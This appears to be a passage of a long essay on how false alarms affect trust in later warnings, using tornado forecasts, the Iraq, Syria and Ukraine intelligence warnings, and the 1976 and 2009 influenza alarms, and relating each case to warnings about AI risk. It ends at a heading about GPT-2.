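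Recent work has not settled the question. Morss and Ash, who with colleagues interviewed 23 survivors of two deadly tornadoes, note that many experts blame complacency when people fail to shelter, but few researchers have checked whether those people were complacent. Bewley and colleagues found that the Weather Service has no data on how the public responds to its messages. In NPR Illinois' *Illinois' climate is changing. Should weather warnings change with it?* (2026), communication researcher Joseph Trujillo-Falcón suggests that people are tired of alerts that interrupt them without telling them what to do. If so, forecasters could reduce the fatigue by including instructions, even if they made as many mistakes.

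### Laboratory evidence, and the case for stating probabilities

Experiments can establish whether false alarms cause people to respond differently to later warnings, because the experimenter decides who gets the false alarms. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz reported early experiments of this kind in his book *Cry Wolf* (1984). He threatened people with an electric shock, called it off, and found that they were less afraid when he threatened them again. But people who are less afraid do not always take less action, and his participants could do little about the shock.

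The University of Washington experiment mentioned earlier did give people a decision to make. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports the experiment, and *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) gives the details. The analysis covered 354 students, who played the manager of a road-salting company on 60 winter nights. Salting cost $1,000 a night and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so the cost-loss rule was to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. A computer advised most of the students to salt when the chance of freezing reached a set threshold, which was 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% depending on the student. Temperatures fell to freezing on 18 of the 60 nights.

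| Chance of freezing at which the computer advised salting | False-alarm ratio | Freezing nights missed | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1.00 means that the advice had no influence, because students who received none would have made the same choices just as often by chance. The top row shows a cry-wolf effect, since the computer with the most false alarms was trusted least and led to the worst decisions. In the bottom row, the computer with a 40% threshold missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights and its advice had no influence, yet students rated it as trustworthy as any other. A warning system can apparently keep people's trust by warning rarely, even when it misses harmful events.

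LeClerc also told half of the advised students the probability of freezing, and this worked better than reducing false alarms. With the threshold at 20%, it cut the average expected cost of their decisions from $1,050 a night to $991. Always following the advice would have cost $920, so giving the probability eliminated nearly half of the excess cost. It also raised compliance and probably trust, though the effect on trust was not significant by the usual standard. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% without giving the probability made no significant difference to costs, trust or compliance.

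The students were playing for only a few dollars, which limits how far the results apply. The false-alarm ratios ran only from 53% to 68%, so the experiment cannot show what would happen if false alarms became rare. Stating a probability can also lead people to take too few precautions when the number is small. In LeClerc's earlier experiments, when the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, students who saw the probability salted less often than those who saw only a temperature, even though salting was still worthwhile. LeClerc considered telling people how much likelier than usual an event is, such as six times as likely as on a typical winter night, but similar figures in medicine have sometimes led people to take unnecessary precautions.

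### What it costs to reduce false alarms

American forecasters have in effect tried raising the threshold for tornado warnings. In May 2011 a tornado killed 158 people in Joplin, Missouri, despite timely and accurate warnings, and concern about false alarms grew. Bewley and colleagues report that the National Weather Service then issued fewer warnings, missed more tornadoes and gave less notice, while the false-alarm ratio fell only slightly. They could not be certain of the cause, but the pattern fits earlier research suggesting that forecasters had begun to require stronger evidence before issuing a warning.

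Simmons defended the change in The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. He saw merit in reducing false alarms because a tornado is more likely to kill people where the false-alarm ratio is high. Lim and colleagues recommend instead that undecided forecasters issue the warning. Without data on how the public responds, the Weather Service cannot tell which policy saves more lives. The most prominent recent complaint has been about missed tornadoes. Gerard's *Southwest severe weather outbreak raises concerns about NWS warnings* (2026) describes meteorologists' alarm that the agency issued no warning for an apparent tornado in New Mexico, although radar showed debris in the air.

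One reform reduced the number of people warned needlessly without requiring forecasters to withhold warnings. Until October 2007, tornado warnings covered whole counties, and Americans spent an average of 234 million person-hours a year under them between 1996 and 2004, according to *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings*. Forecasters now draw the warning around the storm's likely path, so a false alarm disturbs fewer people, although it still counts as one false alarm in the official ratio.

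### How much of this applies to AI

The result most likely to apply to AI is that a warner's reputation can differ greatly from its record. This helps tornado forecasters, because people think they are right much more often than they are, but it may hurt AI companies. Nobody announces a tornado false alarm, whereas newspaper columnists still bring up AI warnings from years ago, and a reader who already distrusts a company will probably remember its warnings as false. The salting experiment also suggests that a developer could protect its reputation by warning less, but it would then miss real dangers. Stating a probability should help AI warnings too, except perhaps when the danger is severe but very unlikely, as many of the worst AI risks are supposed to be.

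The tornado figures can't be applied directly to AI warnings. Forecasters issue thousands of tornado warnings a year, so the false-alarm ratio can be measured precisely. If an AI company had given five comparable warnings and four were false, its long-run ratio could be anything from about 30% to 99%, and its record would be consistent with almost any view of its reliability.

AI warnings also take much longer to prove right or wrong. Black and Ashley (2011) describe earlier work by Simmons and Sutter in which warnings reduced deaths most when people had 10 to 15 minutes' notice. Longer notice went with more deaths than no warning at all, possibly because people decided the warning was false when no tornado appeared. If people lose patience within half an hour, it will be hard to keep them heeding a warning about what AI may do in three years. It will also be harder to tell whether that warning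 was a false alarm, because safeguards on an AI model can prevent the harm it predicted, whereas taking shelter does not stop a tornado.

The people who respond also differ. A household can act on a tornado warning in a few minutes and at little expense, whereas a government that restricts an AI model makes one costly decision for everyone. The Weather Service neither causes tornadoes nor profits from protecting people against them, yet some people still suspect it of lying. An AI developer that warns about its own product gives them far more reason for suspicion. None of these tornado studies measured how people respond to warnings from a source with that kind of stake in the danger.

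## Iraq's missing weapons and the later evidence from Syria and Ukraine

Governments that warn about another country's weapons usually want something from their listeners, such as support for a war. In 2002 and 2003 the American and British governments warned that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and in March 2003 they invaded. Iraq had no such stockpiles. The same two governments later presented much better evidence that Syria's rulers had gassed civilians in 2013 and that Russia was about to invade Ukraine in 2022. Many listeners doubted them, and some brought up Iraq.

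### How the warning about Iraq went wrong

According to the Iraq Inquiry's *Executive Summary*, the British government thought Iraq had hidden materials from earlier UN inspections and revived its weapons programmes once the inspectors left. In September 2002 the government published a dossier with the prominent claim that Iraq could deploy some of its weapons within 45 minutes. The following February the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, held up a vial of powder at the UN Security Council. He asserted that Iraq had stockpiles of biological weapons and the means to produce them, according to the National Security Archive.

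Before the invasion, UN inspectors in Iraq were not finding weapons or factories at the places US intelligence had pinpointed, as The Nation's *Bush Threw Us a 'Curveball'*, an opinion piece hostile to the Bush administration, correctly stresses. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which the occupying powers sent to look for the weapons, found no trace of stockpiles, according to NNBW's *Inquiry says British Iraq intelligence "seriously flawed"* (2004). The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that a British review under Lord Butler concluded that Iraq had not had significant usable stocks, if it had any at all.

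In 2005, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb gave the fullest account of the American error. The Arms Control Association quotes its verdict that the intelligence agencies were "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements. On biological weapons, the commission mainly blamed the agencies' reliance on one Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, who made up a story that Iraq had built mobile laboratories. The CIA had his story only indirectly, and the military intelligence service that handled his reports never tried to validate them, according to findings reproduced on the website 911plus. Analysts discounted warning signs that appeared before October 2002, which suggested he was unstable more than dishonest. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* adds that his reports even influenced judgements on subjects about which he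 claimed no inside knowledge.

Analysts believed Curveball partly because he told them what they expected to hear. According to RFE/RL, Silberman said the agencies had relied on old assumptions from the 1991 Gulf War. Someone who already thinks Iraq has biological weapons will find a story about mobile laboratories plausible, and will then treat it as confirmation. When Powell, the CIA and the others the commission faulted all described the same threat, a listener could easily have counted several separate warnings, although the claim about biological weapons rested mostly on one man. After the invasion, the CIA removed two analysts from their positions for "causing waves" by questioning Curveball, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). The commission nevertheless found no evidence that politics had distorted the intelligence.

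In Britain the inquiries were more critical of how ministers had presented the intelligence. Butler found no deliberate distortion, according to the Acronym Institute, but thought the government had pushed the intelligence to its outer limits. The government's dossier left out warnings about the limits of the intelligence from the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses secret intelligence for ministers. Butler believed readers may have thought the evidence was fuller and firmer than it was (RFE/RL, 2004). The later Iraq Inquiry under Sir John Chilcot agreed that the government had presented the threat "with a certainty that was not justified".

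People who say that Tony Blair and George W. Bush cried wolf over Iraq treat several different failings as one. The informant Curveball lied, most of the analysts who believed him raised an honest, if careless, false alarm, and ministers then exaggerated how sure anyone was. These failings gave later listeners good reason to distrust secret informants and politicians' summaries of what those informants said, but hardly any reason to distrust hospital records or satellite photographs.

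### The sarin attack near Damascus

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with a nerve agent hit opposition-held suburbs of Damascus. In three hours, three hospitals received about 3,600 patients with symptoms of chemical poisoning, and at least 350 people died. The British prime minister, David Cameron, gave these figures to the House of Commons eight days later, when he asked it to support military action in principle. The official record, Hansard's *House of Commons* (2013), records his efforts to distinguish the case from Iraq. He said that nobody was searching for hidden weapons this time, that there were at least 95 videos of the attack, and that even Syria's government accepted that an attack had taken place. But he also admitted that Iraq had "well and truly poisoned" public opinion.

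The videos could not show who had fired the rockets, so Cameron relied on the Joint Intelligence Committee. Its chairman, Jon Day, wrote in *JIC assessment of 27 August on Reported Chemical Weapons use in Damascus* that the regime was "highly likely" to be responsible. The committee reasoned that the regime had used chemical weapons at least 14 times before, that it was attacking the area at the time, and that the opposition could not have mounted an attack on this scale. It had high confidence in all its conclusions except those about the regime's motive. Some of its intelligence was too sensitive for MPs to see.

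In the Syria debate, the Conservative MP Cheryl Gillan refused to "be duped again", and Labour's Roger Godsiff said he would never again believe an assurance from any prime minister. Strong (2015), in *Interpreting the Syria vote*, notes that some MPs suspected the opposition of staging the attack to draw in the West, and ignored official assurances that the opposition lacked the means to do so. Jack Straw, who had been foreign secretary in 2003, said the failure over Iraq had raised the standard of evidence required.

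Some complaints about the evidence came from people who had not already made up their minds against the government. Arms Control Wonk's *Disappointing Syria Documents* (2013) supported a limited strike and judged that a Syrian military unit was probably to blame, but found that the published British and American papers failed to make the case. The Irish Times' *British report on attack is informed speculation* pointed out that the British assessment contained strikingly little scientific evidence.

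UN inspectors were collecting some of that evidence in Damascus while the Commons debated. On 16 September, less than three weeks after the debate, they reported clear and convincing evidence that surface-to-surface rockets had carried the nerve agent sarin. Most of the MPs who had wanted to wait for the inspectors needed to know who had used chemical weapons, but the inspectors' mandate only allowed them to say whether anyone had, which few people doubted.

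The Commons had already rejected the government's motion by 285 votes to 272. It also rejected a rival motion from the Labour opposition by 332 to 220, according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons debate on Syria* (2013).

### How much Iraq had to do with the vote

*Pacifism or Pragmatism?* (Watson, 2018) counted 100 mentions of Iraq in the 2013 Syria debate, along with 114 of "evidence", 83 of "intelligence" and 181 of the UN. These counts show that MPs were thinking about Iraq, but not how it influenced them, because Cameron and his supporters also brought it up to argue that Syria was different. Strong's later *UK intervention in Syria* found that MPs who mentioned Iraq in 2013 were more likely than the average MP to vote against Cameron.

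Even that does not show that Iraq changed their votes. An MP who opposed the strikes for other reasons would naturally cite the most damaging precedent available. Kaarbo and Kenealy (2016), in *Precedents, parliaments, and foreign policy*, accept that it is hard to tell a sincere comparison from a tactical one. Their one piece of evidence for sincerity is that MPs of every party used Iraq as a cautionary tale. In an earlier study of the US Congress, the use of historical comparisons followed party lines, as one would expect if politicians were using them only as tactics.

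War weariness is the most popular rival explanation, but it alone cannot explain how MPs voted. Only 22% of the public supported British intervention, and Cameron acknowledged the country's fatigue. But the Labour motion, like the government's, left open the possibility of force. Strong calculates that 492 of the 575 MPs who voted on at least one of the two motions, or 86%, supported one or the other. Only 47 voted against both. The same House also approved air strikes against the Islamic State group in Iraq 13 months later.

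Party politics explains the result better. Both motions required a report from the UN inspectors and a second vote before any military action, and one senior Liberal Democrat saw no substantive difference between them. Yet no MP voted for both, and nearly 90% of those voting followed their party. Cameron had recalled Parliament hastily, had done little to persuade his doubtful backbenchers, and lost Labour's support late. Strong concludes that bargaining within and between the parties largely determined the outcome.

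The margin was so narrow, though, that several explanations can be true at once. If seven MPs had switched sides, the motion would have passed by one vote. Thirty Conservatives voted against their own government, so better party management could easily have saved the motion, but distrust left over from Iraq could just as easily have turned seven MPs against it.

Iraq also affected Britain's response to Syria in a way that did not depend on doubts about the evidence. British prime ministers can legally go to war without asking Parliament, but Blair asked in 2003 and won by 412 votes to 149, a result that Straw recalls in Parallel Parliament's *Syria and the Use of Chemical Weapons Debate* (2013). Later governments treated this as a precedent. Cameron told President Obama that he had to proceed in steps, including at the UN, because Iraq had damaged public confidence. Without Iraq, Cameron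 might not have held the vote he lost in 2013. His successor, Theresa May, ordered what Strong calls an essentially identical operation in April 2018 before going to the Commons, where she won. By then the share of speeches mentioning Iraq had almost halved, and 56 MPs who had opposed Cameron or abstained in 2013 voted with her, while only 13 moved the other way.

Some MPs' objections did not depend on whether the warning was true. James Arbuthnot, the Conservative chairman of the defence committee, was one of the few who admitted to having believed Blair. In his speech, also on Parallel Parliament, he asked what a strike would achieve if any country able to make a non-stick frying pan could make chemical weapons. An MP with that doubt could believe the warning and still expect no benefit from acting on it. Watson thinks such doubts about strategy mattered more than Iraq did.

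None of these scholars treats Iraq as the main cause of the defeat. Kaarbo and Kenealy call it one contributing factor, partly because it shaped public opinion and deepened existing splits. Ralph (2013), in *The vote was not British isolationism*, interprets the vote as a demand for proper UN procedure, and that demand as a way to move on from Iraq. On the evidence they present, Iraq clearly made MPs ask for more proof and more procedure, but it is uncertain whether it made them vote against the motion.

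### The warnings about Ukraine

By October 2021 American intelligence officials had detailed information that Russia was planning a large attack on Ukraine. In December they told The Washington Post that Russia could soon have 175,000 troops on the border. The British government and the Estonian intelligence service shared their view, but the French and German services and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, did not. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022.

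On 11 February 2022, a reporter asked Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, whether a country that had been through Iraq didn't deserve to see the intelligence behind the warning about Ukraine. Sullivan gave three reasons to treat this warning differently, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (2022). The government had used intelligence in 2003 to start a war and was now trying to prevent one. Iraq's weapons were supposedly hidden, whereas anyone could see more than 100,000 Russian troops. And the government had predicted the build-up months earlier and had been right in November, December and January.

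His first reason is weak, since a government with good intentions can still be mistaken. The second is sound but incomplete, because French intelligence had followed the build-up closely and still thought an invasion unlikely. Both sides accepted that Russia could invade, but they disagreed about whether Vladimir Putin intended to.

The record of correct predictions was Sullivan's best argument. Suppose a reliable source would certainly have predicted each month's build-up, while a careless one had an even chance of getting each month right. Three correct predictions would then multiply the odds that the source was reliable by eight. That figure is probably too high, because a build-up that has begun tends to continue, so the second and third predictions were easier than the first. Even so, the record was a much better answer to a sceptic than an appeal to good faith.

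The Americans damaged this record a little by predicting specific dates. Officials expected an attack on 20 January, and President Biden told allies that one could come on 16 February. No attack came on either day. Sullivan was more careful in public, saying only that an invasion could begin at any time, possibly before the Winter Olympics ended on 20 February. He declined to give a percentage and called it "a very distinct possibility". Critics soon invoked the boy who cried wolf, according to RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal*, and others pointed to the old claims about Iraq. The warning looked like a false alarm on 17 February, a week before the invasion began.

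It is hard to say how many European officials doubted the warning about Ukraine because of Iraq. Taipei Times' *The Phone Call* (2026) draws on interviews with more than 100 insiders to explain why other intelligence services did not believe the Americans and British. Bayoumi's column about that investigation, *America lied about the Iraq war. Then they weren’t believed about Ukraine*, attributes the disbelief largely to the 2003 Iraq war. Bayoumi's best evidence is a heated conversation in which an unnamed European foreign minister told the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, "I'm old enough to remember 2003".

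That is only one minister, and the reasons that doubters gave publicly had more to do with Russia. France's most senior general said his country's services had expected the conquest of Ukraine to have a "monstrous cost", and so thought Russia would choose another option. They were right about the cost but wrongly assumed that Putin would see it as they did. Zelensky also thought an invasion would be irrational, and he had another reason to play down the danger because talk of war was frightening investors and hurting Ukraine's economy. Nasha Niva recounts that President Macron of France and Chancellor Scholz of Germany still believed they could dissuade Putin and flew to Moscow in February to try.

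Iraq gave some Europeans a convenient reason to doubt the American warning that Russia would invade Ukraine, but there is little evidence that it was their main reason. France and Germany opposed the Iraq war and doubted the warning, while Estonia supported the war and believed it. But Estonia also borders Russia and spent decades under Soviet rule, which would make its officials readier to expect an invasion whatever they thought of American intelligence.

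### What publishing the evidence changed

In 2022, the American and British governments declassified intelligence about Russian plans as events unfolded, including a warning that Russia might stage an attack on its own side as a pretext for invading Ukraine. They had not done this on such a scale before. Commercial companies such as Maxar also sold satellite images that showed the troops, so journalists and their readers could confirm that an army was there without having to trust the CIA.

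This openness made a staged pretext less believable and gave Western governments time to prepare sanctions and send Ukraine weapons. After Russia invaded, it also did much to restore the reputation that American and British intelligence had lost over Iraq. The warnings had described the build-up, the likely assault on Kyiv and the approximate date, which hardly anyone could have done by predicting war with Russia every year until it happened.

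But publication did not persuade the people who most needed persuading before the invasion of Ukraine. The images confirmed the build-up, which everyone accepted, but the evidence about Putin's intentions came from sources that the Americans would not reveal. French military intelligence changed its mind only on the eve of the invasion, after allies had given it more information. Similarly, videos and UN inspectors established that there had been a chemical attack in Syria, but MPs still had to take the government's word for much of the evidence about who had ordered it. Outside checks, including outside evaluations of AI models, restore belief only if they address the point in dispute.

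Governments could sometimes do more to show that their evidence was sound without publishing all of it. During the Syria debate the Conservative MP Julian Lewis (2013), in *Foreign Affairs*, asked Cameron to show the secret material to members of Parliament's intelligence committee, who had top-secret clearance and disagreed among themselves about intervention. If members on both sides had said the intelligence was sound, their statement would have been hard to dismiss as the government promoting its own case. It would not have helped Arbuthnot, who wanted to know whether bombing would work.

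Disclosure also does not guarantee that the whole warning is right. American and British officials correctly warned that Russia would invade, but they overestimated its army and underestimated Ukraine's ability to resist. Anyone who trusted their judgement in general because they had predicted the invasion would have expected Kyiv to fall.

### What the mistakes cost

The Iraq war killed 179 British troops, almost 4,500 American personnel and more than 100,000 Iraqis, according to MPR News' *Iraq inquiry chief* (2016). The false alarm was only part of the cause. Blair had other grounds for wanting Saddam Hussein gone, and said in 2004 that he could not honestly call removing him a mistake. But weapons were the central public argument for the invasion, and Blair probably could not have won his vote without that argument.

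The harm done by the later disbelief is much harder to measure. Obama postponed his strike on Syria after losing his main ally. Within weeks, Syria agreed to give up its declared chemical weapons under a deal between the United States and Russia. A few days of bombing might never have achieved that. But the deal did not end the danger, and May ordered strikes in 2018 after another chemical attack. Cameron's defeat may have led to more Syrian deaths, but nobody can say how many, or what share of them to blame on the mistaken warnings about Iraq.

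Ukraine's slower response left its forces north of Kyiv outnumbered by about twelve to one in the first days of the invasion. Ukrainian commanders had expected the main attack in the eastern region of Donbas and treated the Russian forces north of the capital as a diversion. They had been fighting in Donbas since 2014 and thought the ground north of Kyiv was unsuitable for an offensive. For those reasons, they would have misjudged the attack even if the Americans had never been wrong about Iraq.

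## The influenza alarms of 1976 and 2009 and readiness for Covid-19

Health officials, like intelligence agencies, often have to warn before the evidence is complete. Governments that heed them must buy vaccines, drugs and masks, which go to waste if the danger does not come. In 1976 the United States bought vaccine for an influenza pandemic that never arrived, and in 2009 many governments bought it for one that proved milder than they had feared. The French then argued bitterly about the cost, and over the next ten years the country let most of its emergency stock of masks disappear.

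### Swine flu at Fort Dix

In January 1976 an army recruit at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill, refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. The Center for Disease Control (CDC) found swine flu in samples from him and three other recruits. *The Swine Flu Affair*, a study by Neustadt and Fineberg that the US health secretary commissioned after the episode, explains why this worried experts. The virus was apparently passing from person to person, which nobody had reported on this scale since the 1920s. People under 50 had no specific antibodies to it. Experts also believed that a similar virus had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed about 500,000 Americans.

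The Army eventually identified 13 cases, and Neustadt and Fineberg report that as many as 500 recruits may have caught the virus. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, put the number at more than 200. David Sencer was the CDC's director at the time, and Donald Millar managed the programme there. By March, investigators had found no person-to-person spread outside the camp.

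The CDC's outside advisers met on 10 March. Most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic somewhere between 2% and 20%, but they did not tell each other so, because they regarded the figures as personal judgement and not science. Within two weeks the risk sounded very different:

| Date in March 1976 | Who described the risk | How they described it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | The advisers, privately | A chance of 2% to 20% |
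| 13 | Sencer, in a memo to his superiors | A "strong possibility" |
| 15 | David Mathews, the health secretary, to the budget director | The virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976" |
| 24 | President Gerald Ford, to the press | "A very real possibility" of an epidemic |

Part of the trouble was that officials merged two questions, whether the virus would spread and whether it would be as deadly as the 1918 flu. If an adviser thought the virus had a 2% chance of spreading and, if it did, a 2% chance of being that deadly, the chance of another 1918 was one in 2,500. If both chances were 20%, it was one in 25. The phrase "strong possibility" could refer to either estimate, despite the hundredfold difference between them.

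Mathews asked for the probability, and a senior health official told him it was unknown. Mathews reasoned that it must be greater than zero, and that no politician could tell voters after a disaster that he had declined to act on a risk of 2 or 5%. Ford got the same answer. Neustadt and Fineberg say in their closing chapter, *Reflections*, that Sencer and Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, were proud of refusing to give a number. The refusal made it very hard to change course later, because the danger presumably shrank as months passed without another case, but officials had no estimate to lower.

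Sencer also presented making the vaccine and giving it to everyone as a single decision, to be taken within two weeks. Only manufacturing was that urgent, because the companies needed to buy eggs to grow the virus in. One adviser, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would lead the government to store the vaccine instead of using it, and nobody answered him. CDC staff had a serious objection to storing it, which was that air travellers could carry the virus across the country in the two weeks vaccination took to produce immunity. Neustadt and Fineberg would still have preferred to make the vaccine and wait for a second outbreak before starting mass vaccination. Some sceptical officials told them they could have planned and completed the vaccinations within two months of the virus reappearing, although two months is a long time in a pandemic.

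Some of those involved saw that they might be blamed whatever they did. One CDC official recalled expecting people to accuse the agency of crying wolf if no pandemic came, and to be furious about missing their shots if one did. But another official warned Sencer how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator. Officials evidently feared being blamed for deaths more than for waste.

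### The end of the vaccination programme

Vaccinations began on 1 October 1976, and the government suspended the programme on 16 December because of cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that often paralyses people and sometimes kills them. By then more than 40 million people had been vaccinated, twice as many as in any previous flu season but far short of the 95% of the population that Cooper had told Congress he wanted to reach. Investigators later counted about 530 cases of the syndrome among people who had recently had the vaccine, and estimated that it had caused roughly one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated. In a severe pandemic the vaccine's benefits would have far outweighed that risk, but it had no benefit in 1976 because swine flu was not circulating.

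Vaccination cannot explain why no pandemic came in 1976, because the virus had stopped being detected months before anyone was vaccinated. The outcome did not prove the advisers wrong either, since their private estimates put the chance of no pandemic at 80% or more. But the public never heard those estimates, and judged the government by President Ford's request for enough vaccine for "every man, woman, and child".

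It is uncertain how much the 1976 programme damaged trust. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* quotes a claim that it set off a lasting public backlash against flu vaccination. Neustadt and Fineberg, writing in 1978, thought the effect on the general public was small and perhaps positive, since millions of people may have heard of flu shots for the first time, but they admitted that nobody had good information. They were much surer about the effect on doctors, journalists, members of Congress and the officials involved, who remembered the programme as a fiasco or a tragedy. More than a year later, some of those officials still flushed or lost their voices when they talked about it.

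The false alarm also hindered protection against a flu that did exist. In January 1977 a different strain, A/Victoria, broke out in a Miami nursing home. The only available vaccine against it came mixed with the swine flu vaccine, which the government had just withdrawn. Joseph Califano, the new health secretary, believed his experts, but the vaccine they wanted was being withheld because of the earlier mistake. He released the mixture after much debate.

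### The pandemic of 2009

When another swine flu virus, a new type of H1N1, spread in 2009, Government Executive's *Flu's Fine Line* (2009) recalled the "overwrought reaction" of 1976 and asked whether the government would repeat its mistakes. This time there was a pandemic, which the World Health Organization (WHO) declared on 11 June 2009. The WHO said that most patients were having mild symptoms and recovering fully.

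Critics soon used the mildness of H1N1 against those who had raised the alarm. Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor who led the health subcommittee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, called it a false pandemic that drug companies had promoted for profit. In June 2010 the assembly accused WHO and national governments of wasting public money and causing unjustified fear. The same month, Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter reported in the BMJ, a British medical journal, that scientists who had helped write WHO's pandemic guidance had also done paid work for companies that stood to gain from it. WHO had not published those interests.

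Harvey Fineberg, who had co-written the study of the 1976 programme, chaired the committee that reviewed WHO's response. In 2011 the committee criticised WHO for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret and for having no consistent way to describe how severe a pandemic was. But it found no evidence of wrongdoing and no sign that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions. A determined critic could discount that conclusion because WHO had appointed the committee. But the BMJ's evidence of conflicts of interest could not show that the pandemic declaration was wrong, because WHO's criteria depended on where the virus was spreading, and by June 2009 it was clearly spreading on several continents.

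Much of the quarrel came from confusing spread with severity, which had also distorted the message in 1976. WHO used "pandemic" to mean that a new virus had spread widely. Many listeners took it to mean a disaster like that of 1918, and until May 2009 a page on WHO's website had described pandemics as causing enormous numbers of deaths.

The disease was also deadlier than it seemed at the time. Laboratories had confirmed only about 18,500 deaths worldwide, but most people who die of influenza are never tested for it. In 2012 Fatimah Dawood of the CDC and her colleagues estimated that the virus had killed about 284,500 people in its first year, with a plausible range from 151,700 to 575,400. Ordinary flu may kill at least as many in a typical year, but it mostly kills older people, whereas Dawood's team estimated that 80% of those who died in 2009 were under 65. The 2009 warning was therefore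 at worst exaggerated rather than false, and critics who called the pandemic fake were wrong.

### How France lost its masks

France ordered 94 million doses of H1N1 vaccine, assuming each person would need two. One dose was enough for most people, fewer than 6 million people were vaccinated, and in January 2010 the government cancelled 50 million doses. Politicians and newspapers attacked the health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, for buying far too many.

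By then France also had a very large stock of masks, which it had begun to build up because of bird flu. Planners in the mid-2000s had considered a pandemic with up to 20 million people ill and 210,000 dead in France, according to testimony at the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. Deroche, Jomier and Vermeillet (2020), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d’enquête*, the report of the Senate's Covid-19 inquiry, describe the target. The state wanted a billion surgical masks, enough to give every patient a box of 50 if a quarter or more of the population fell ill. It also wanted a billion FFP2 masks, which fit closely and protect the wearer. In 2009 it held about 1.7 billion masks in total. Figures in Borowczyk and Ciotti (2020), in *Rapport d’information*, the National Assembly's inquiry, trace what happened next:

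| End of year | FFP2 masks | Usable surgical masks |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 483 million | 730 million |
| 2014 | 308 million | 758 million |
| 2016 | 0.7 million | 754 million |
| 2018 | 36,000 | 122 million |
| 2019 | 300 | 97 million |

France received its last large order of FFP2 masks in 2011 and then let the stock expire. Health workers had disliked them in 2009, when they used at most 48 million of the 180 million the state handed out. In 2011 the government's public health council advised using them more selectively but also recommended keeping a stock. Officials planned to start buying again in 2014 but never did. They relied on a 2013 document from the national security secretariat, under which employers could decide whether to store masks for their staff. The health ministry took this to mean hospitals and doctors should supply themselves. Both inquiries reject that interpretation,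 and representatives of private clinics, family doctors and pharmacists testified that nobody had told them about it.

The government kept its surgical masks until 2018, when it tested the oldest ones against a newer standard and declared 613 million unfit for use. Jérôme Salomon, the director general of health, ordered 50 million replacements, and another 50 million if money allowed, although he knew that 63 million of the 99 million good masks would expire in 2019. The ministry had decided to keep a small stock and buy more quickly in a crisis. When it asked French suppliers how many masks they could make, only one company replied. In an emergency, that company could produce 8.2 million masks a month after a 12-week delay, and France could have 15% of them, or about 1.2 million a month.

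### How much the criticism of 2009 mattered

In their chapters on the masks, neither inquiry puts a figure on the effect of the 2009 criticism, and they give it different weight. Borowczyk and Ciotti say that nobody should underestimate its effect. They quote Didier Houssin, director general of health in 2009, as saying that the criticism played a major part in weakening France's preparations. Francis Delon, a former head of the national security secretariat, told them that ministers had learned it was politically safer to do too little than too much. But their summary of the causes lists a false sense of security after H1N1, a wish to save money, and a shift of attention to terrorism from 2015.

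Deroche and colleagues blame the shortage directly on the 2018 decision not to replace the surgical masks. They find no real reason for that decision except money, and they also blame the earlier failure to replace the FFP2 masks. In their account of the masks, the criticism of 2009 comes up only through Houssin, who said preparations had lapsed for both political and financial reasons.

Houssin and Delon have a stake in this argument. Houssin helped run the response that the critics attacked, and Delon led the secretariat when it issued the document that health officials later used to excuse the missing FFP2 masks. But some of the dates support them. The government last updated its influenza pandemic plan in 2011. It rehearsed the plan four times between 2005 and 2009, but only once after that, in 2013. The value of all its emergency medical stocks fell from €992 million at the end of 2010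 to €472 million at the end of 2014, although some of that fall was probably due to H1N1 supplies expiring.

This explanation fits the surgical masks badly. Marisol Touraine, health minister from 2012 to 2017, said she had refused to switch to a small stock, and the number of masks barely changed while she was in office. The criticism probably helped to end the exercises and the purchases of FFP2 masks, but it could only have been a distant cause of a decision made by a different official eight years later. The criticism is also hard to separate from the budget cuts, because the critics had complained about money and saving it was a natural way to answer them. Xavier Bertrand, who became health minister in late 2010, recalled a feeling that the government had overdone its response at great expense and that it was time to economise.

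French officials had spent heavily and seen few deaths, and the public concluded that they had wasted the money. Quiggin saw the opposite incentive in the Y2K repairs, where officials could safely overspend because a quiet New Year seemed to prove them right.

### Believed but unprepared

When the coronavirus spread in early 2020, French health workers were short of masks until about the end of April. The government ordered roughly four billion, at up to 30 times the usual price, and many arrived weeks too late. The whole 2009 stock would have covered less than half of that order, but it would have been available before the deliveries arrived. By luck, the state still had some of its condemned masks, because a fire at a chemical plant near the incinerator had interrupted their destruction in September 2019. Officials found non-medical uses for some of them.

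French officials stopped rehearsing for a pandemic and let the masks expire even though they still believed in the danger, so disbelief does not explain the shortage. Official defence reviews in 2013 and 2017 had both warned of a dangerous new pandemic, and the first had described a virus crossing from animals to people. Deroche and colleagues found that the health ministry had noticed the new virus early, although the rest of the government was slow to follow.

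An alarm that people think was false can therefore do harm even if nobody doubts the next one. In quiet years, people use it to argue for cutting the resources needed to respond to the next warning, so believing that warning is not enough when it comes. The same could happen with AI if a government tired of warnings closed the team that tests new models. It might fully believe a later warning but have nobody left to check it or respond.

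## GPT-2, the language model OpenAI held back in 2019

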